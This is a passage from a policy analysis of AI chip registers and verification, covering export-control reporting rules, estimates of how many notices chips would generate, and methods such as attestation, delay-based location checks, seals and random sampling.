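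To apply this cap, someone has to keep a running total of chips sent to two groups of customers, which the monthly reports for the five countries do not provide. This total counts only shipments, so it would not change if a Chinese buyer scrapped half its chips or left all of them in boxes.

Policy Risk also reports that exporters must give the Bureau a list of the Chinese buyer's intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or have a parent company there. The laboratory test and the list both provide information from before the sale. The conditions also include physical security at the buyer's site, which should make theft or resale harder, but Washington would not learn from them about a lawful move from one rack to another.

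### Duties that Washington has withdrawn

The United States has twice come closer to requiring notices like New START's. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government any very large computing cluster they acquired, built or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Bureau finalized the proposal.

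Those reports would have covered clusters inside the United States, where American companies have many of their chips, but export controls do not. A company that moves 20,000 chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Ohio has not exported them, so the November rule does not apply. Any agreement with China would have to cover chips inside the United States too.

The other attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, one of its exceptions for smaller orders required advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equal to about 200 H100s. A buyer also had to tell the Bureau when it reached its limit for the year. The advance notice resembled New START's 48-hour rule for missiles leaving a factory. Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade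 law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the Bureau announced that month that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and ended the Data Center Validated End-User program. Under that program, the Bureau could approve a data center operator once and let it receive chips without a new license for each shipment. A similar program for other goods remains, according to National Law Review. An approved operator has a continuing relationship with the government and could lose its approval, so it is a more natural source of reports about what happens inside a data center than an exporter that may never visit.

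### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way of checking their location before companies could export them. Exporters would have to tell the Bureau promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, was with a different user, or had been tampered with. A House committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, and the Senate has considered text on the subject for its annual defense bill.

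Cotton's text would also allow the Bureau to record each exported chip's location and current user, and to require companies to provide the information it needed. If the Bureau used this power, it would have something close to a register of chips outside the United States. It would learn of a lawful sale from one data center to another because the sale would appear as a change of user.

However, the duty to report promptly covers only suspicious events. An exporter would have no reason to contact the Bureau if a customer took 5,000 chips out of storage and installed them at the same declared address. A location check would not reveal the change either, since the chips would still be at that address.

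### Malaysia and the European Union

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November that the government plans to require data center operators to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know which companies are behind each data center and where it is located, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 have begun operating.

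Johari described companies that had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. If companies had to report only imports, those chips would still be counted as in Malaysia after they had left. Malaysia has controlled exports and transit of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, so it could subtract the chips that leave with a permit, but not those smuggled out.

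Johari did not specify whether the plan would require operators to report chip models or serial numbers, or whether officials would visit the sites. He later clarified that it would cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The count might then exclude chips that Chinese companies design and make without American technology, which would be a serious gap in any agreement meant to cover both American and Chinese chips.

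The government expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027. Meanwhile, the trade ministry has no details of operators' Chinese customers. According to The Jakarta Post, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had not had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Companies that only provide a building, power and cooling may not know who ultimately uses the chips inside.

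The European Union requires reports on data centers and AI models. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report energy use, water use and other figures every year. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 50 of these servers would reach the threshold, but the operator does not have to list the chips. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. The developer gives this notice after using the chips, which could be anywhere.

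### Following 20,000 chips through the reports

A hypothetical purchase shows what would be reported under these duties combined. An American cloud company buys 20,000 H100s for use in Malaysia, and a server maker ships them there from Taiwan. The right-hand column assumes that Malaysia's plan becomes law as Johari described it and that the 2025 controls stay in force.

| Event | Report to Washington | Report to Malaysia |
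|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips arrive at a warehouse | Monthly report | Import count |
| Company moves them into its own data center | None | None, but electricity use rises |
| Technicians swap a failed chip for a spare | None | None |
| Company returns 100 failed chips to the United States | None | Export permit |
| Supplier sends 100 replacements | Monthly report | Import count |
| Company sells 4,000 chips to another American company in Malaysia | Monthly report | None |
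| Company rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer | License, before the rental starts | Possibly, as customer information |
| Company destroys 500 old chips | None | None |

The US government has no record of the chips moving into the data center because US regulations treat a move within a foreign country as a transfer only if the end user or end use changes. Here the same company holds the chips throughout and always meant them for a data center. The rental needs a license even though the company is American, because the exemption for American companies does not override other controls. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out this limit on the exemption.

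The quantities in the three monthly reports add up to 24,100 chips. A careful analyst would subtract the 4,000 that changed hands within Malaysia and get 20,100. The true number is 19,500, since the company also sent back 100 failed chips and destroyed 500. The error would grow every year, because the reports record chips that arrive but not chips that are returned to the United States or destroyed. New START avoided this by requiring a notice for each elimination and a new full inventory every six months.

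Repairs appear in reports to Washington only when a chip crosses a border. If the company sent the 100 failed chips to a workshop in Singapore, US law would treat this as a re-export, which would need a license or a monthly report unless an exception applied. The monthly form has no field for the reason for a shipment, so the repair would look like a sale. A workshop in Malaysia could repair the chips without any report to Washington, as long as their end user and end use stayed the same.

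Malaysia's electricity figures are the only information in the table that might reveal the move from warehouse to cluster. The servers holding the 20,000 chips could draw about 25 megawatts before cooling. If an operator reported the imports but its electricity use did not rise, officials could ask whether the chips were in storage or had left the country. Tom's Hardware, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power use alone. That is a good reason not to treat the figures as a chip count, but a rise of 25 megawatts would still suggest that the operator had switched on a lot of equipment.

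A direct record of the move would have to come from the data center operator. The server maker in Taiwan knows that it delivered 2,500 servers to a warehouse but may never learn when technicians mounted them.

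## How many notices AI chips would generate

At New START's rate of about 0.8 notices per item per year, the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies had shipped by the end of 2025 would generate about 16 million notices a year. The rate for chips would probably be higher, because New START's rate comes from two shrinking arsenals, while the stock of chips is growing fast and each new chip would need several notices before it is first used.

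### The formula

A better estimate adds up deliveries, repairs and relocations:

notices a year = (new chips × events per delivery) + (chips in stock × share removed for repair each year × events per repair) + (chips relocated × events per move)

An event is any change in one chip's status or location that someone would have to report. The formula starts from the case with the most notices, in which every event for every chip needs its own notice.

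A chip that goes straight from the packaging plant to a data center causes three events: it leaves the plant, arrives at the site and enters a rack. If it passes through a server maker, it causes five. A repair causes two if technicians fix the chip on the premises and put it back. The faulty chip in the earlier example, which an operator replaced with a spare and a repairer then destroyed, caused five. Moving a working chip to another site causes four, because the chip leaves its rack, leaves the site, arrives at the new site and enters a rack there.

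The formula leaves out notices for retired chips, which are still few. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of the chips sold in 2025 should leave service between 2028 and 2031. Each will then need at least one more notice.

### How many chips there are

By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for each chip model add up to 7.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025, a rate of about 10 million a year.

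These figures are estimates based on revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The database counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has installed them, and doesn't subtract retired chips. It therefore can't show how many of the 20 million are in racks, which a register would have to establish first.

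The number of notices would grow with the number of chips, which can rise much more slowly than their computing power. Epoch AI's table lists about 780,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, as shipping in the third quarter of 2025. For the same quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power rose from about 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. Faster chips would make each notice more important without adding to the workload.

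### How often technicians remove a chip

Operators publish failure counts more often than removal rates. The best-known count comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused about half of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*.

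An interruption is not a removal, because a restart clears many faults. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page, takes the 148 interruptions that Meta blamed on faulty GPUs and scales them to a year:

148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1 percent

Its central estimate is 4 percent, assuming that about half of the GPU interruptions required a replacement. Memory errors add little to that estimate. About 10 percent of H100s a year have a memory error that the chip can't correct, but in 92 percent of those cases the chip switches to spare memory and stays in its server.

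*Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, by two Nvidia engineers (Hoffman and Smith 2026), uses an illustrative daily failure rate of 0.01 percent, not a measured one, to show why a fleet of 10,000 GPUs has a failure every day. That rate would be 3.65 percent a year.

The lowest figure comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a model from 2017. Over a year, the operators recorded 58 incidents but replaced only one GPU, or 0.8 percent. The paper's figure of 6.25 percent also counts two network cards and five CPUs. Because the 0.8 percent figure rests on a single GPU failure, the true rate could easily be as high as 4 percent. A range of 1 to 6 percent, with a central estimate of 4, fits all of this evidence, but none of it comes from a large operator's removal records.

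### One site with 100,000 chips

Suppose technicians at a data center with 100,000 chips remove 5 percent of them a year, and each removal needs two notices:

100,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 10,000 notices

A site with 200,000 chips that removed 5 percent of them in a year would send 10,000 notices, one more than New START's numbering allowed a whole country in a year. At removal rates of 1 to 6 percent, the site would send between 2,000 and 12,000. An operator could easily stay within the numbering limit by grouping its entries into one message every five days. At 10,000 entries a year, it would send 73 messages with about 137 entries in each.

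The total rises if technicians replace a whole board of eight chips whenever one fails. For the same 5,000 failures, they could then remove 40,000 chips from racks and install another 40,000, generating 80,000 notices.

Some sites are already much larger. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was due to have about 1 million of the company's Trainium2 chips online by early January 2026, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). If 5 percent of those chips needed repair each year and each repair required two notices, the campus would generate 100,000 repair notices a year, or about 274 a day. Filling the campus would have generated 3 to 5 million notices, as many as 30 to 50 years of repairs.

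### A national stock

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the U.S. share of chips is the same, the United States had about 14.4 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and was adding 7.2 million a year.

That shortcut doesn't work for China, whose chips are weaker on average. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, has only about 15 percent of an H100's computing power by Epoch AI's measure. The H20s, older A800s and H800s, and Huawei Ascend chips in Epoch AI's table total about 3 million, of which about 1.3 million shipped in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the vast majority of such chips to Chinese companies. The total excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

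The table applies the formula to both countries. The relocation shares are assumptions, since operators seldom disclose how many chips they move between sites.

| | US, low | US, middle | US, high | China, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips a year | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 1.3 million |
| Events per delivery | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chips in stock | 14.4 million | 14.4 million | 14.4 million | 3 million |
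| Removed for repair each year | 1% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Events per repair | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Relocated each year | 1% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Events per move | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delivery notices | 21.6 million | 28.8 million | 36.0 million | 5.2 million |
| Repair notices | 0.3 million | 2.0 million | 4.3 million | 0.4 million |
| Relocation notices | 0.6 million | 2.9 million | 5.8 million | 0.6 million |
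| **Total** | **22.5 million** | **33.7 million** | **46.1 million** | **6.2 million** |

The middle case for the United States has about 16,000 times as many notices as New START's average for both countries combined. Deliveries make up 85 percent of the total, so even a large error in repair rates would change it only slightly. Deliveries are also the easiest to report, because nearly all AI chips come from one company's plants and pass through a fairly small number of server makers.

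### Ways to cut the number

The reductions below all start from the middle case for the United States, 33.7 million notices. The first four come from changing what counts as a separate entry, and the last two from changing how governments collect entries or who they collect them from.

| Rule | Entries a year | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per eight-chip server for deliveries and moves | 6.0 million | Whether each server still holds its chips |
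| One entry per 72-chip rack for deliveries and moves | 2.5 million | The same, and whether each rack still holds its servers |
| Server entries, plus START I's rule for chips removed but still on site | 4.8 million | How many slots are empty and which chips are on shelves |
| Server entries, plus a repair allowance | 4.0 million | Where the chips within the allowance are |
| One message every five days from each site | 33.7 million | None, if every event keeps its own entry |
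| Exemption for small sites | Somewhat fewer | All chips at exempt sites |

Reporting by server accounts for most of the reduction in entries. It doesn't reduce the 2 million repair entries, because a technician who swaps one chip changes the contents of a server that stays in place. Once deliveries and moves are reported by rack, repairs make up about four-fifths of the remaining entries. The rack figure is optimistic because many chips come in groups smaller than a rack.

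A repair allowance would reduce the number of notices, but it would need a low absolute ceiling for each site. A government might let each operator have 2 percent of its chips out for repair at any time and report only the total each quarter. Two percent of the American stock is 288,000 chips, and 2 percent of a single site of 100,000 chips is 2,000. By the arithmetic behind the MIRI draft's limit, 2,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in about six days. Even with a ceiling, inspectors would still want the identifiers of the chips the allowance covered.

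Spare chips raise the same problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of GPU errors on the American research supercomputer Delta, projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more machines than their work requires to keep running through GPU failures. An honest operator of 100,000 chips could therefore have good reason to keep 5,000 to 20,000 extra, and the number alone would not show whether they were prudent spares or a stockpile.

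If AI chip reporting adopted START I's rule of counting a removed item as still in place, each repair would generate two fewer entries, one for the chip removed and one for the spare installed. Governments would lose little if they counted all chips at a site toward one limit. But if the limit covered only installed chips, they would no longer see removals and installations, the changes they most wanted to know about.

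A size threshold would exempt many owners from reporting but would not reduce the number of entries much, because the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle) own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread a training run over many sites, and give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

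Governments could also stop tracking old chips. Epoch AI found that the last leading AI model trained on a given chip appeared a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. But old chips remain useful for running models. The second-hand V100s in *DumpsterCluster*, which cost about $60 each, ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Dropping old chips would make sense in an agreement about training large models, but much less in one about the use of AI.

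### Two systems that already handle this many records

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and national authorities send the changes to the agency, much as chip companies would report through their governments. The agency receives on the order of a million accounting records a year, fewer than the 2.5 million entries in the rack case but close enough to suggest that an international body could handle that many.

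Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a government must report a change in its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, so the deadline for a change on 1 March is 30 April. The IAEA can work with reports this slow because plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years and the agency's inspectors and cameras watch the most sensitive plants in the meantime. A 60-day delay in reporting chip movements would be long enough for several large training runs.

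The International Atomic Energy Agency's treatment of discrepancies is a useful guide for chip reporting. When one country reports sending nuclear material abroad, the agency looks for a matching receipt from the other country and asks questions if there isn't one. It also bases its goals on a "significant quantity," which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would require. Small differences are normal because plants weigh and sample powders and liquids. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted exactly, so a difference of one means a clerical mistake or a missing chip.

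American drug tracing covers far more items, since Americans buy billions of packages of prescription medicine a year. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 required manufacturers to put a serial number on each package and companies to exchange electronic records whenever packages change hands. Instead of creating a central database, the law requires each company to keep its own records for six years and produce them, usually within a day or two, when officials investigate a suspect product.

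Congress gave the drug industry ten years to build a system for tracing packages of medicine, but the industry needed longer. When the deadline arrived in November 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed another year because it feared that missing or faulty data would hold up medicines. It then exempted companies that had tried to connect their systems until May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies. Small pharmacies had until 27 November 2026. If one package in a thousand had a wrong record, billions of packages would produce millions of mismatches, and each mismatch might stop a delivery.

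Wholesalers scan the number on a sealed case and use the manufacturer's list to infer which packages are inside. Reporting chips by server takes the same shortcut. A packing mistake goes unnoticed until someone opens the case.

Drug tracing and nuclear accounting both get much of their strength from having two parties to each transfer, who keep separate records and often have a commercial reason to complain. Chip deliveries would have the same advantage. But when an operator moves a chip from a shelf to a rack in the same building, it would write the only record, so checking that move would depend most on inspection or on evidence from the chips themselves.

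### What operators already record

Large operators already have much of what they would need. Data center inventory software normally records each server's serial number, rack and position. NetBox, a widely used open-source program, also has a status field for each device, with choices that include "planned," "staged," "active," "failed," "inventory" and "decommissioning." These do not match the seven chip statuses exactly, but an operator could translate most of them automatically. Nvidia's management software can also read a data center GPU's serial number while the machine is running.

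The biggest companies follow repairs closely because idle chips are expensive. Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for both its Nvidia chips and its newer AMD chips, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's automatic system for diagnosing faulty machines cut downtime by 18.3 percent on GPU machines and 16.1 percent on TPU machines. The system also shortened quality checks on new hardware by about a quarter, so Google's staff evidently test machines before relying on them. A notice system could draw on the same records, although the companies keep them to run their machines, not to prove anything to outsiders.

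A company that rents its chips is less able to report their status. Hoffman and Smith, who manage large fleets of rented GPUs, describe some hardware states as "invisible" to the customer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use. The cloud companies that house those chips would therefore have to file the notices.

Records are least complete where chips change hands. Nvidia and other vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI notes that the finished servers can reach their owner later and take weeks or months more to start working. Epoch AI's headline figures also leave out vendors' unsold inventory. A reseller may list its stock only by product code and quantity, and a repair contractor may record the customer's server but not the individual chips it removed.

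Small owners have the fewest records. *DumpsterCluster* explains that people who buy second-hand hardware get no vendor support, so they must learn to diagnose and repair it themselves or replace it more often. An owner who scraps a GPU after a failed repair may have no invoice, certificate or service record to attach to a notice. The drug law's timetable suggests phasing in a register with chip designers and server makers first, large cloud companies next, and resellers, repairers and small owners last, although chips held by that last group are the most likely to go missing.

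### What would set the limit

A direct connection between companies' inventory systems and a government database could easily handle the volume of messages. Spread over a year, 33.7 million entries come to about one a second, and at 500 bytes each they would take up 17 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. New START's forms would not work at this scale, since officials filled them in for only a handful of events a day.

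Errors are a bigger problem. If 1 percent of 6 million server-level entries were wrong, the receiving government would have 60,000 discrepancies a year, or 164 a day. Software could immediately return most of them, such as entries with a serial number that doesn't exist or arrivals with no recorded departure. If the software and the companies settled 99 percent, 600 a year would remain. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and a team at a data center might need days to find one server.

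Even perfect notices would not fix errors in the starting list. Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), according to You and colleagues. The lower estimate may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If Beijing declared 400,000 chips, Washington would have no good way to tell whether the list was complete.

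The hardest limit is resolving discrepancies, and their number depends largely on the accuracy of the first inventory. A 99.9 percent accurate register would still have the wrong status or location for 14,400 of the 14.4 million American chips. Honest mistakes would be scattered over many companies, leaving some sites with more chips than declared and others with fewer. Diverted chips would all be missing, probably from a few owners. Inspectors could start with the sites whose errors ran in one direction, as IAEA officials look for losses that add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. A government that understood this would take a few chips from each of many sites to keep every shortfall within the normal error, but it would then have to bring the chips together or link them over a network.

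## Checking that a chip is where the notice says

A government that received a chip register, kept current by notices, would want to check whether each chip has the location and status listed for it, and whether the other side has chips it never listed. Inspectors can test the register by choosing entries and looking for the chips, but this gives them no information about unlisted chips.

### Printed numbers and built-in keys

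The simplest check is to compare a chip's serial number with the register, but labels are easy to copy. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the scheme allegedly replaced servers that had gone to China with replicas that did not work but had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors should therefore check that equipment runs and look for signs that someone has moved a sticker.

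Newer chips also contain a private key, a secret number unique to the chip, which makes attestation possible. The checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key, producing a code that no other device should be able to make. The checker then tests this code against a public key that the manufacturer has certified for that chip. Because the random number is new each time, an old reply can't be reused. The signed message can also include measurements of the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, so that a chip with altered firmware fails the test.

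Attestation is only as reliable as the protection of the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the H100 has such a key, but that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They added that better-protected chips would take at least two years.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by physical differences between them, so that a stolen key would not be enough to impersonate one. Their method recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how quickly each part of a GPU reached its memory and found that the pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. They also told two GPUs apart without error, but the two were different products, and a register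 would need to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model.

### Estimating location from a reply

A signed reply proves which chip sent it but not where the chip is. GPS would not help much, because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed measuring how long the reply takes to arrive, a method that is less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

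The method uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the random number and times how long the signed reply takes to return. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, two-thirds of the speed of light, so:

greatest possible distance = ½ × reply time × 200,000 km per second

A reply that takes one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers of the landmark, and one that takes ten milliseconds puts it within 1,000. Suppose a notice lists a chip at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply in one millisecond. The chip cannot be in China, or even in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative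 that uses past measurements from each landmark to find the most likely location.

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, that the signal took a roundabout route, or that someone added a delay. Landmarks therefore need to be close to the declared sites.

Alpay and Alpay first used 30 public measurement points to locate a rented machine that was supposedly in Sofia. The smallest circle they could draw around its possible locations had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out nine false locations but not Reykjavik. They then used 169 probes from a worldwide measurement network to place another machine, which had an Nvidia B200, within 44 kilometers of its claimed site. They placed a third machine, which had fewer probes nearby, within 270 kilometers. These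 were ordinary rented machines, and the timing came from their network connections, not from signed replies by the GPUs. The results are therefore evidence of how well distance measurement works under easy conditions, not of how well it would withstand a hostile state.

A check accurate to 44 kilometers would confirm that a chip had moved from one city to another, but not that it had moved from a warehouse to the data center next door. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give a much more precise location. Even a rough check can catch some false notices about status. If a chip that is supposed to be in storage replies to a landmark, it has power and a network connection, and its owner would need to explain why.

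Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be ready in about a year, sooner than the two years or more that Scher and Thiergart estimate. The estimates differ mainly because Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling harder and more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want chips that can resist a government with billions of dollars and physical access to them. An agreement between the United States and China would face the harder problem of resisting a government.

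*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most feasible way to locate chips. It also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

### What Nvidia now offers

The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster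 has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centers and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the service would estimate a chip's location from its delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based location services. The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now free and generally available. According to Nvidia, it attests GPUs daily or on demand, but only Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin ones. Owners of H100s and H200s can use it to monitor their chips but not to attest them.

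On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that Commerce Department auditors can check which chips the companies have and where. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025.

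Some locations in the service are measured, but the operator supplies the "compute zone" under which the service groups machines. According to Nvidia's documentation, the zone comes from software that the operator installs and sets up, and a machine without a zone appears as "unassigned." A compute zone is therefore a statement by the operator, like a notice, and needs the same checking.

Fleet Intelligence would not be enough for an agreement between rivals, because an American company runs it and it covers only that company's products. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Even for American export controls, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Two rival governments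 would probably want joint control of the landmarks, and Huawei's chips would need a similar system of keys.

### Chips that cannot reply

A chip without power cannot sign anything, so a landmark gets no response from a chip in a warehouse box, on a truck, or dead on a repair bench. It also gets no response from a chip running at a secret site with no internet connection. When a notice lists a chip as stored, the lack of a response therefore does not show whether the owner is honest.

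The table shows what remote checks can establish for chips that have left the factory.

| Listed status | What a remote check can show | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Identity and rough location | Occasional visits to confirm the rack position |
| In transit | Nothing | Matching records from sender and recipient, seals or trackers |
| Stored | Nothing, unless the chip replies when it should be off | Seals, cameras and visits |
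| Removed for repair | Usually nothing | The same, plus tests of chips that still run |
| Converted or restricted | Identity and rough location, but not always the restriction | Repeated visits |
| Destroyed | Nothing | A witness |

Seals are the cheapest of these methods. Inspectors could count the chips in a crate once, close it with a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the crate, and check only the seal on later visits. They could also plug a few stored chips into a test server and have them sign a random number, which a replica could not do.

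Cameras would cover the time between visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, whose cases reveal tampering, and a related system that adds laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. They warn that AI can now generate fake live video, and suggest using cameras that sign their footage and making unscripted requests to the staff on screen. They consider visits more effective than video but too costly for routine use.

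Governments could track chips in transit by putting trackers in the crates. US authorities have secretly done this with selected shipments, according to Reuters, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker with its own battery works while the chips are off, but it shows only where the crate is, and the chips may no longer be inside.

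### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not look at all of the roughly 14.4 million AI chips in the United States, but a random sample would tell them a good deal. If a share *f* of the entries is false, each random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. So:

chance of finding at least one false entry ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the entries are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The size of the stock hardly matters. The exact figure is 95.3 percent for a stock of 10,000 chips and 95.1 percent for 14.4 million. The share of false entries matters a great deal:

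| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 14.4 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,440,000 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 144,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 14,400 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 1,440 | 29,956 |

A cheat would need far less than one percent of the American stock. If 20,000 chips were missing, 0.14 percent of the entries would be false, and 300 checks would have a 34 percent chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 2,160 checks. If another 0.1 percent of the entries were honest mistakes, those checks would find about three missing chips and two clerical errors, and inspectors would have to investigate all five to tell them apart.

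Remote checks could make the sample much smaller. If installed chips have to reply every day, an owner who has diverted some will tend to list them as stored or in repair, since chips with those statuses aren't expected to reply. Suppose 288,000 American chips have one of those two statuses and all 20,000 missing chips are among them. About 7 percent of the entries are false, so 42 random checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on chips that cannot reply but still visit some that can.

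The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but chips are moved in servers. If a smuggler took whole servers, an inspector who opens 38 eight-chip servers sees 304 chips but makes only 38 independent checks. With 1 percent of the servers missing, the chance of noticing is 32 percent rather than the 95 percent the formula gives for 304 checks.

Random sampling also requires inspectors to travel a lot, since 300 servers might be at 100 different sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having holders send in some of the chips instead. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the holders perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives on time was almost certainly in the country when the request went out. Rival governments would need a receiving office that both trusted. The chip's status could also differ from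 the one reported, so this method would check location better than it checked whether a chip was in storage or under repair.

### Chips out for repair

Repairs are harder to follow because the chip that comes back is often a different one. In the earlier example, chip 9 replaced the faulty chip 5. Once chip 9 is running, it can sign with its own key, so the operator cannot pass it off as chip 5. But chip 5 has left the network, so it can no longer confirm anything by itself.

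From then on, the register depends on matching reports from the operator and the repairer. A manufacturer that replaces chips under warranty has its own reason to check what it receives, because it gives a working chip in exchange.

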